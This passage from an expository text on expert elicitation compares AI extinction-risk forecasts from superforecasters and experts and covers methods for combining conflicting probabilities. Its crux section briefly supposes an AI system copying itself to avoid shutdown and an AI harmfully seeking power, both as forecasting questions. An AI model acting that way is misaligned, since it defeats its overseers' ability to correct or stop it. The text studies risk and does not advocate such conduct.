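The highest average was about 20 times the lowest. Duffield's estimate was low because he relied heavily on the recent past and expected new eruptions to stay in Crater Flat, a neighbouring valley. His 90% range doesn't overlap Thompson's, so at least one of the two ranges must miss the true value. That alone doesn't suggest overconfidence, because if ten experts are well calibrated, we should expect about one of their 90% ranges to miss.

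Only about a third of the total variance came from differences between the experts. The rest was uncertainty the experts themselves acknowledged, mainly because there had been so few eruptions to count. When the analysts drew a thousand imaginary panels at random from the ten experts, the results changed little, so they concluded that repeating the whole exercise would probably give a similar answer. This is reasonable if the ten experts were typical of their field, but resampling them can't reveal a view that none of them held. Some researchers outside the panel later suggested frequencies as high as 1 in a million a year, 20 times the top of the combined range, though other geologists disputed this.

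Even modest differences could matter to regulators. Federal rules for the site later let analysts ignore events with less than about a 1 in 100 million chance per year. Four of the ten experts had averages below that threshold, while the combined average was above it.

In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the experts had assumed. The government had the assessment redone with new data and models, and this was finished in 2008. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*, the average rose slightly and the median fell slightly. But the 90% range widened to between about 1 in 1.7 billion and 1 in 10 million, and its upper end roughly doubled.

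New data usually make people more certain, so the wider range is mild evidence that the first panel was overconfident, though surprising survey results can also widen a well-calibrated range. The similar averages show that the procedure gives fairly stable answers, but not that the answers are right, and checking that would take longer than anyone can wait.

### When do test scores carry over?

A test score is useful only if the test questions resemble the target question. They should draw on the same knowledge, cover a similar length of time and be hard for the same reasons. Cooke and colleagues describe how officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on the classical model throughout a long volcanic eruption that began in 1995. Scientists there could make forecasts about the volcano and later compare them with what it did, so the test questions could match the target questions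 about as closely as anyone could hope.

Test questions can also closely match the question about the town's wells. The agency could ask the hydrologist and the consultant to predict arsenic readings near older waste ponds on similar rock, then compare their predictions with the recorded readings. If the consultant's ranges were too narrow for the older ponds, they are probably too narrow for the new one. But if both experts do well, their scores give little reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 8% estimate, and the agency still has to decide how to combine them.

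For an unprecedented harm, nobody can show that the test questions are similar enough to the question of interest. An expert on engineered diseases could answer questions about past outbreaks, vaccine trials or how often novices complete a laboratory procedure. Good answers would show that she knows the field and gives ranges that reflect her uncertainty. But her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to cause one and whether a new pathogen would spread as designed, and she can't determine either from past outbreaks.

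Experts who share a false assumption can all do well on test questions and still be wrong about the target question. Lord Kelvin might have scored very well on questions about how solids lose heat, but he was badly wrong about the age of the Earth. His main mistake, as the engineer John Perry pointed out in 1895, was to assume that the Earth is rigid inside and loses heat only by conduction. His ignorance of radioactivity explains little of the error.

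Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that differences between questions explained more of the variation in performance than differences between experts. So if the target question is much harder than the test questions, even the best-scoring expert may do badly on it.

Like the Brier score, the calibration score is almost no help in checking very small probabilities. Over twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one answer below her 5th percentile and one above her 95th, which is barely enough to check those 5% tails. She can be well calibrated at those percentiles and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about events she gives a 1 in 10,000 chance.

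Researchers can test a panel's calibration on questions with known answers, but not on the catastrophe itself. A bad score on those questions is more informative than a good one. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true answer half the time on familiar questions, they are unlikely to be better calibrated on an unfamiliar one. An expert who scores well may still misjudge the catastrophe in ways the test questions didn't reveal.

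An agency can split the hazard into steps and test the panel on the steps for which there are data. For the waste pond, these might include both the liner and the groundwater. For a biological attack with help from AI, they might include a novice's success at single laboratory tasks, but not the number of people who would try. If the panel's ranges span a factor of 3 for the tested steps and a factor of 300 for the untested ones, the agency should publish the two sets separately, so that readers don't take the panel's good results on the tested steps as evidence that its other ranges are reliable.

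## How accurate are expert forecasts of AI risk, and why do they differ so much?

Nearly every step towards a catastrophe caused by AI is untested, and forecasters who score well on other questions may not be accurate on this one. The most elaborate attempt to collect probabilities for such a catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats, and the rest were generalist superforecasters.

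### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but most of the important questions in this one would not be resolved for decades, and nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest guesses scored best.

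The method assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth. If so, the best way to predict a careful stranger's answer is to work out a careful answer oneself. But a participant can also do well by knowing what the others tend to believe. Someone who privately puts a risk at 10%, but has heard that most superforecasters put it below 1%, will predict less than 1% for them and gain nothing by thinking further about her own estimate.

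Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This could be a reason to trust the lower numbers, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

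The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, and participants refined their forecasts with a team over four stages. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most of the money rewarded something other than forecasting extinction, such as persuading others or predicting smaller events that might lead to it.

### A gap of eight to one

The table gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

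| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates differ even more within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. At least a quarter of the experts therefore gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster.

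The experts' expectation that powerful AI would arrive sooner explains only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Under this assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

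Participants also disagreed about whether a powerful AI could kill everyone, and whether it would. Those who gave low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI could use many methods, such as engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. Participants were also divided over whether people would hand control of critical systems to AI. Some thought people would see this as too risky, while others thought it would be too efficient to resist.

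Four months of such arguments changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI far surpasses people should also forecast this way.

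Neither group was a random sample of its field. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual project were probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. A different sample of AI experts might have given a quite different median.

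### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

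Both the concerned group and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's median as 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end, and the sceptics' as 0.10% and 0.12%. The sceptics influenced the concerned group's drop less than it seems. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

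Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, and focused mainly on those that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

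Two imaginary participants from the institute's report help to explain why even a good crux does so little. The concerned one puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. Her possible future estimates must average out to her present one:

(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%.

If she expected the news to reassure her on balance, she should already have lowered her estimate. The sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming discovery that would raise his estimate to 3.37%. Without that discovery, his estimate would fall to 0.41%.

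If the discoveries are independent, there is a 4% chance that both happen, which would bring the two estimates within a factor of two of each other. There is a 64% chance that neither happens, in which case her estimate goes from 25 times his to 72 times his. New evidence will therefore most likely push the two estimates further apart, although both people are reasoning correctly.

The real groups also differed in what evidence would change their views. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how AI safety research would turn out, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI harmfully seeking power. Progress on ordinary AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would not have changed either group's views much.

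The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They gave a 40% and 30% chance, respectively, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic in 2450.

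This difference seems to come from views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Both starting points are analogies, and a 2030 test result can hardly show which is better.

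### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

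| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

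Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rule that nothing changes would also score well on a catastrophe until the catastrophe happened. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that trends continue either.

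Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-run risks. One hope behind the tournament was that short-range accuracy would give others a reason to trust a participant's forecasts about 2100, but the accuracy scores give almost no help to an official choosing between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI, 3% and 0.38%.

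Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions. The two groups differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions could easily be too few to reveal a modest link. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The groups clearly differ on this one, as superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

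Even if only the AI questions count, the experts' clear win on them doesn't establish that their estimate of extinction risk is right. If the four results in the table were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI improves, so they are closer to one success than to four, and a person can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about the danger. When the superforecasters supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction only to 1%. Their mistake about speed is a good reason to expect a higher estimate from them now, but not a reason to expect one as high as the experts' 6%.

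### What the newest panels asked

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute again asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time the experts answered for two futures, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

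| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular future, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. An expert who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk at 6% by 2100. This is half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but the people were different, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The difference between the rows is not purely the effect of faster AI, because a world with rapid progress might also have different governments, laws and rivalries.

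The same survey also covered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for members of the public. Superforecasters are therefore not sceptical of every harm from AI.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, seems far more alarming at first. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With reasonable extra precautions, five kinds were still above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts gave at most 1% by the same year.

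Much of this difference comes from how the studies define "catastrophic". In the MIT study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of something intangible such as privacy. The financial threshold is about the same as the one the panel used for its smaller disaster. The MIT study also reports means, while the panel reports medians. If nine of ten experts say 1% and the other says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

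The way people are asked to express a probability can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about human extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. The odds version apparently also gave examples of very rare events, so the format may not be the main cause. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who usually have an opinion before anyone asks, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 10,000, far larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

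These problems should be smaller for narrower questions. The institute has also asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate how much language models add to biological risk. Researchers can ask such a panel about particular abilities and safeguards, and later check some of the answers.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of extinction from AI should have no role in public policy. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for forecasts of AI extinction.

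The first is induction from similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, but there is no such theory for AI. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate how often a large impact will occur by using physics and their observations of thousands of small ones.

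That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record on everyday forecasts is little evidence that a forecaster judges rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better using a standard score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

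They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. They therefore argue that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, since a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they do not object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects.

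Much of this is right, especially about the missing theory, but how quickly a track record can expose an overestimate depends on the mix of questions. Using only rare events would expose a large one much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If her 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore show that she exaggerates rare events, though not that she exaggerates this one. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if anyone's forecasts deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because domain experts tend to forecast worse. In the tournament's first results, a year later, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI.

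A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk. And if a policy should be good even when the risk is negligible, it should arguably also be good when the risk is high.

Another possible reply is to keep the numbers but show how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side has a star, and three others may have one, but nobody has looked at them. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. This probability interval reflects the uncertainty about the three hidden sides, whereas choosing a single number would require guessing what is on them. The method works well for the die because everyone can count its sides,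 but for AI, people would still have to argue about both ends of the interval.

A more basic difficulty is that a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a safety law would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government would value the loss from that catastrophe at $200 trillion. The law's expected benefit equals its cost when

p × 0.1 × $200 trillion = $20 billion,

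so the threshold is p = 0.1%. A government that compares costs and benefits and rejects the law is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if no official ever wrote down a number. Leaving the forecasts out of the discussion only makes that assumption harder to see and to criticise.

The disagreement matters to this decision only if the threshold lies between the two groups' estimates. The final estimates of the 2023 project, 0.12% and 20%, are both above 0.1%, so both groups should support this law if they accept the other figures. If the law cost $60 billion, the threshold would be 0.3% and the groups would be on opposite sides. One of the sceptics made a similar point about a slightly different risk, saying that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and so called for the same policy response.

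Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the law's effect is as much a guess as the probability. If restricting AI increased the risk, as they expect, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction. They could also say that a government may refuse to act on a claim it cannot justify to its citizens, without believing that the claim is false. Courts acquit people they suspect are guilty for much the same reason. But a court is protecting one defendant from the state, while a government deciding about AI has to justify its decision both to the companies and users a restriction would burden and to everyone a catastrophe would kill.

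## Should conflicting estimates be combined, and how?

The 2023 project on AI risk ended with two median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. A government that wants one figure for its cost-benefit analysis could take the arithmetic mean:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%.

It could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The sceptics' odds are 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the concerned group's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

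√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173.

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%, so the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of six.

The arithmetic mean lies halfway between the estimates in percentage points, while the geometric mean lies halfway in ratios, at about 14 times the lower odds and a fourteenth of the higher. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. So one alarmist can keep an arithmetic mean high, and one overconfident sceptic can pull a geometric mean close to zero. For example, if one physicist gives a black-hole disaster a chance of 1 in 10⁴⁰ and another gives it 1 in a million, the geometric mean is 1 in 10²³.

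An analyst can also give the experts different weights, perhaps based on their answers to test questions. The averaging formula may matter more than the weights. With 90% of the weight on the sceptics, the arithmetic mean is 2.1%, which is higher than the geometric mean with equal weights.

### What each formula assumes

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares the formulas by the properties a good one should have. With an arithmetic mean, the combined probability of an event depends only on what the experts said about that event, which isn't true of the geometric mean. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.11% for deliberate misuse of AI and 0.01% for loss of control, while the concerned group's 20% consists of 1% and 19%. If an analyst takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and rescales the results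 to add up to 100%, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.85%. That is half the earlier figure, although neither group's total has changed, whereas the arithmetic mean is still 10.06%.

The geometric mean has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. When all the experts share new evidence and interpret it in the same way, updating each expert's estimate and then combining them gives the same answer as combining the estimates first and then updating the result.

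For example, a safety test might give a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This multiplies everyone's odds by ten, which raises the sceptics' estimate to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14.8% whether the analyst updates the estimates before or after combining them. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 36% if the analyst updates first and 53% if the analyst combines first. Dietrich and List point out that someone who controls when evidence comes out could exploit such a difference.

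They conclude that the arithmetic mean can be a fair compromise but not the best use of the experts' evidence. This may be too harsh, because the arithmetic mean is also the right calculation for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct model and gives each an even chance, as with the sound and flawed designs of plant B. For that person, the test result is also evidence about which group is right, because the concerned group thought the result more likely. The concerned group's weight should therefore rise from 50% to 73%, and the weighted arithmetic mean of the updated estimates is then also 53%. Averaging before updating and updating before averaging give different answers only if the analyst keeps the weights fixed.

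Both averages also assume that if all the experts agree, their shared answer is the right one to report. That makes sense if they have all seen the same evidence, but not if each has seen something different. Imagine two geologists who both start from a 10% chance that a fault is active. Each finds a separate piece of evidence and arrives at 20%. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, so the combined figure should be above 20%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases. With two experts, the calculation is

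combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / starting odds,

which gives 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.111 = 0.5625, or a probability of 36%.

The table applies all three formulas to the AI estimates.

| Formula | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% |
| Multiplication, if both groups started from 50% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication, if both groups started from 1% | 2.9% |
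| Multiplication, if both groups started from 0.1% | 23% |

The last figure is higher than either estimate. If everyone started from 0.1%, the sceptics' evidence raised their estimate slightly and the concerned group's evidence raised theirs a great deal, so the combined evidence supports a higher estimate than either group's evidence alone.

The participants had exchanged arguments for eight weeks, so they shared much of their information. Multiplying their estimates would count that information twice, which is a reason to use one of the averages instead. But the groups disagreed largely because they started from different views of how the world changes, and none of the formulas can show which view is better.

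### When an average matches nobody's view

Granger Morgan, who has spent decades asking climate and energy experts for their judgments, thinks it is usually better not to combine them. He argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the results should show the range of expert judgment, because experts who use very different models may not recognise the combined answer as anyone's view. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) had raised the problem earlier.

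Averaging conflicting estimates can produce a value that none of the experts believes. Suppose one hydrologist thinks the rock under a waste pond is cracked and expects arsenic to reach the town's wells in about 10 years. Another thinks the rock is solid and expects it to take 50 years. The average is 30 years, which both reject. If the town waited until year 30 to start testing its water, it would be 20 years late if the rock is cracked and 20 years early if it is solid. An agency could instead average the experts' full probability distributions, which would show one peak at 10 years and another at 50. This is better, but readers still wouldn't know that the experts disagree about cracks, or that drilling might resolve the disagreement.

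Morgan objects most firmly to combining experts' distributions and then using the result in a non-linear model, meaning one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. Multiplying the steps of a hazard can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, the state hydrologist gave 40% for the leaking liner and 20% for the groundwater, while the company's consultant gave 20% and 5%. Averaging each step first gives 30% × 12.5% = 3.75%, while averaging their final answers of 8% and 1% gives 4.5%. The first result is lower because averaging each step separately ignores that the hydrologist was more worried about both.

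Adding more experts may not help either, at least for quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an accident. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single best forecasts sometimes miss by enormous amounts. These extreme errors are common enough that the average forecast may not stabilize as the panel grows.

One argument for combining the estimates is that the government has to choose a single policy, even though the sceptics and the concerned group disagree. If an analyst gives an official only the two estimates, the official will probably combine them anyway, perhaps by relying on whichever they heard last. Clemen and Winkler (1999) also note that people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, and an official who picks one expert loses the information from the others.

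*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests analysing the decision separately with each expert's judgments. The analyst can do the same with each averaging formula. The safety law in the earlier example cost $60 billion and was worth passing at any probability above 0.3%. The sceptics would reject it, but both averages are above that threshold, so the government doesn't need to choose between them. If the law cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 5%. Only the arithmetic mean would exceed that, so the government would need to know which average its analysts had used.

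### Probability intervals

An analyst can avoid choosing a formula by reporting a probability interval, here from 0.12% to 20%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts give such bounds instead of a single probability.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two ends of the interval as buying and selling prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if a certain event happens. Someone who gives the event a 5% chance would buy the ticket for less than $50 and sell it for more. Someone whose interval runs from 0.12% to 20% would buy it for less than $1.20 and sell it for more than $200. At any price in between, the interval gives no reason to do either.

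A wide interval correctly shows that the evidence doesn't support a precise answer, but its main drawback is that it may not rule out any of the options a government is considering. For example, the 5% threshold for the $1 trillion law lies well inside this interval. The range of a panel's answers also depends entirely on the lowest and highest answers, so asking more experts can never narrow it.

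A wide interval may stay wide after new evidence arrives. If both groups interpret the evidence in the same way, both odds change by the same factor, and the higher odds remain about 208 times the lower. After the alarming safety test, the interval would run from 1.2% to 71%. Reassuring evidence of 25 to 1 would instead move it to between 0.005% and 1%, which would settle many decisions even though the ratio between the groups' odds would be unchanged. Someone who starts with an interval from 0% to 100% learns nothing from such evidence, because no finite factor moves either end. For frequent events, such as pump failures, two estimates of the rate will usually converge as data accumulate, but a single catastrophe doesn't provide the repeated observations this requires.

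An interval can also be too narrow. Morgan notes that for more than twenty years, the ranges physicists recommended for the speed of light didn't contain the value they accept today. The interval from 0.12% to 20% covers the two groups' medians, but a better-informed estimate could fall outside it.

### Belief and plausibility

An interval doesn't show why it is wide. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), the CSET brief with the example of the half-seen die, recommends separating the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and what nobody knows. The method comes from a theory that the mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

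For the die, the support for a star is 1/6, the support against is 2/6 (the blank sides) and the ignorance is 3/6 (the unseen sides). Lohn writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. *Belief* is the support for a star, 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the support against, 4/6. Someone who must give a single probability could use only the visible sides and divide the support for a star by the total support for and against, which gives 1/3. That assumes the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones. If each hidden side were as likely to have a star as not, the probability would be 5/12.

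Lohn argues that a single probability can hide important differences. A 25% chance of catastrophe could come from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete, with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who thinks there is almost no evidence either way, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group, whose starting estimates were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it, although nobody asked them whether this was so.

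To show how the triplets combine, Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of the first by each part of the second:

- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

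Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, for both belief and plausibility. The computer scientist Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

The results change if the experts are less confident or if the analyst trusts them less. In the table, "30% reliable" means the analyst keeps 30% of each expert's support for and against, and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

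| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No evidence against, the rest ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Two experts at 15% and 20% can produce a combined answer of 4.2% because both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. Dempster's rule without ignorance is the same as the multiplication above with a starting point of 50%, and relative to that starting point, each expert has found strong evidence against a catastrophe. If they had started from 1%, multiplying would give 81%. The independence assumption becomes absurd with a larger panel. Under Dempster's rule, ten experts who each say 20% and admit no ignorance would have a combined probability of about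 one in a million. If they had all read the same few papers, 20% would be a far more sensible summary.

Lohn recommends a geometric mean of the triplets when experts have assessed the same evidence. For the two 30% reliable experts, this gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%. Lohn credits the method with external Bayesianity but defines the term as a different property, that the order of combining the experts doesn't matter. The plain average passes the brief's test for that property. With experts at 10%, 20% and 60%, the result is 37.5% whether we average the first two and then average the result with the third, or average each of the first two with the third and then average the two results.

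In the brief, Lohn also acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting answers, and calls this an important shortcoming. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards the two diagnoses they disagree about, which makes the tumour certain. Lohn adds that belief and plausibility are still guesses about something nobody can measure, and that analysts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice.

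Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that it offers a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the same 1990 paper, Pearl argued that the methods for combining that evidence can't use this richness, and that the resulting beliefs can be a poor basis for decisions. The AI example supports this distinction between describing evidence and making decisions. The triplets help experts explain what they know, but a government given a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% still has to decide how to act.

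### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The UN's climate panel also separates how likely something is from how much people know about it, but with less mathematics. Its *likelihood* scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). Its *confidence* scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how far experts agree. The panel could give plants A and B the same likelihood of an accident, but it would have more confidence in the figure for plant A.

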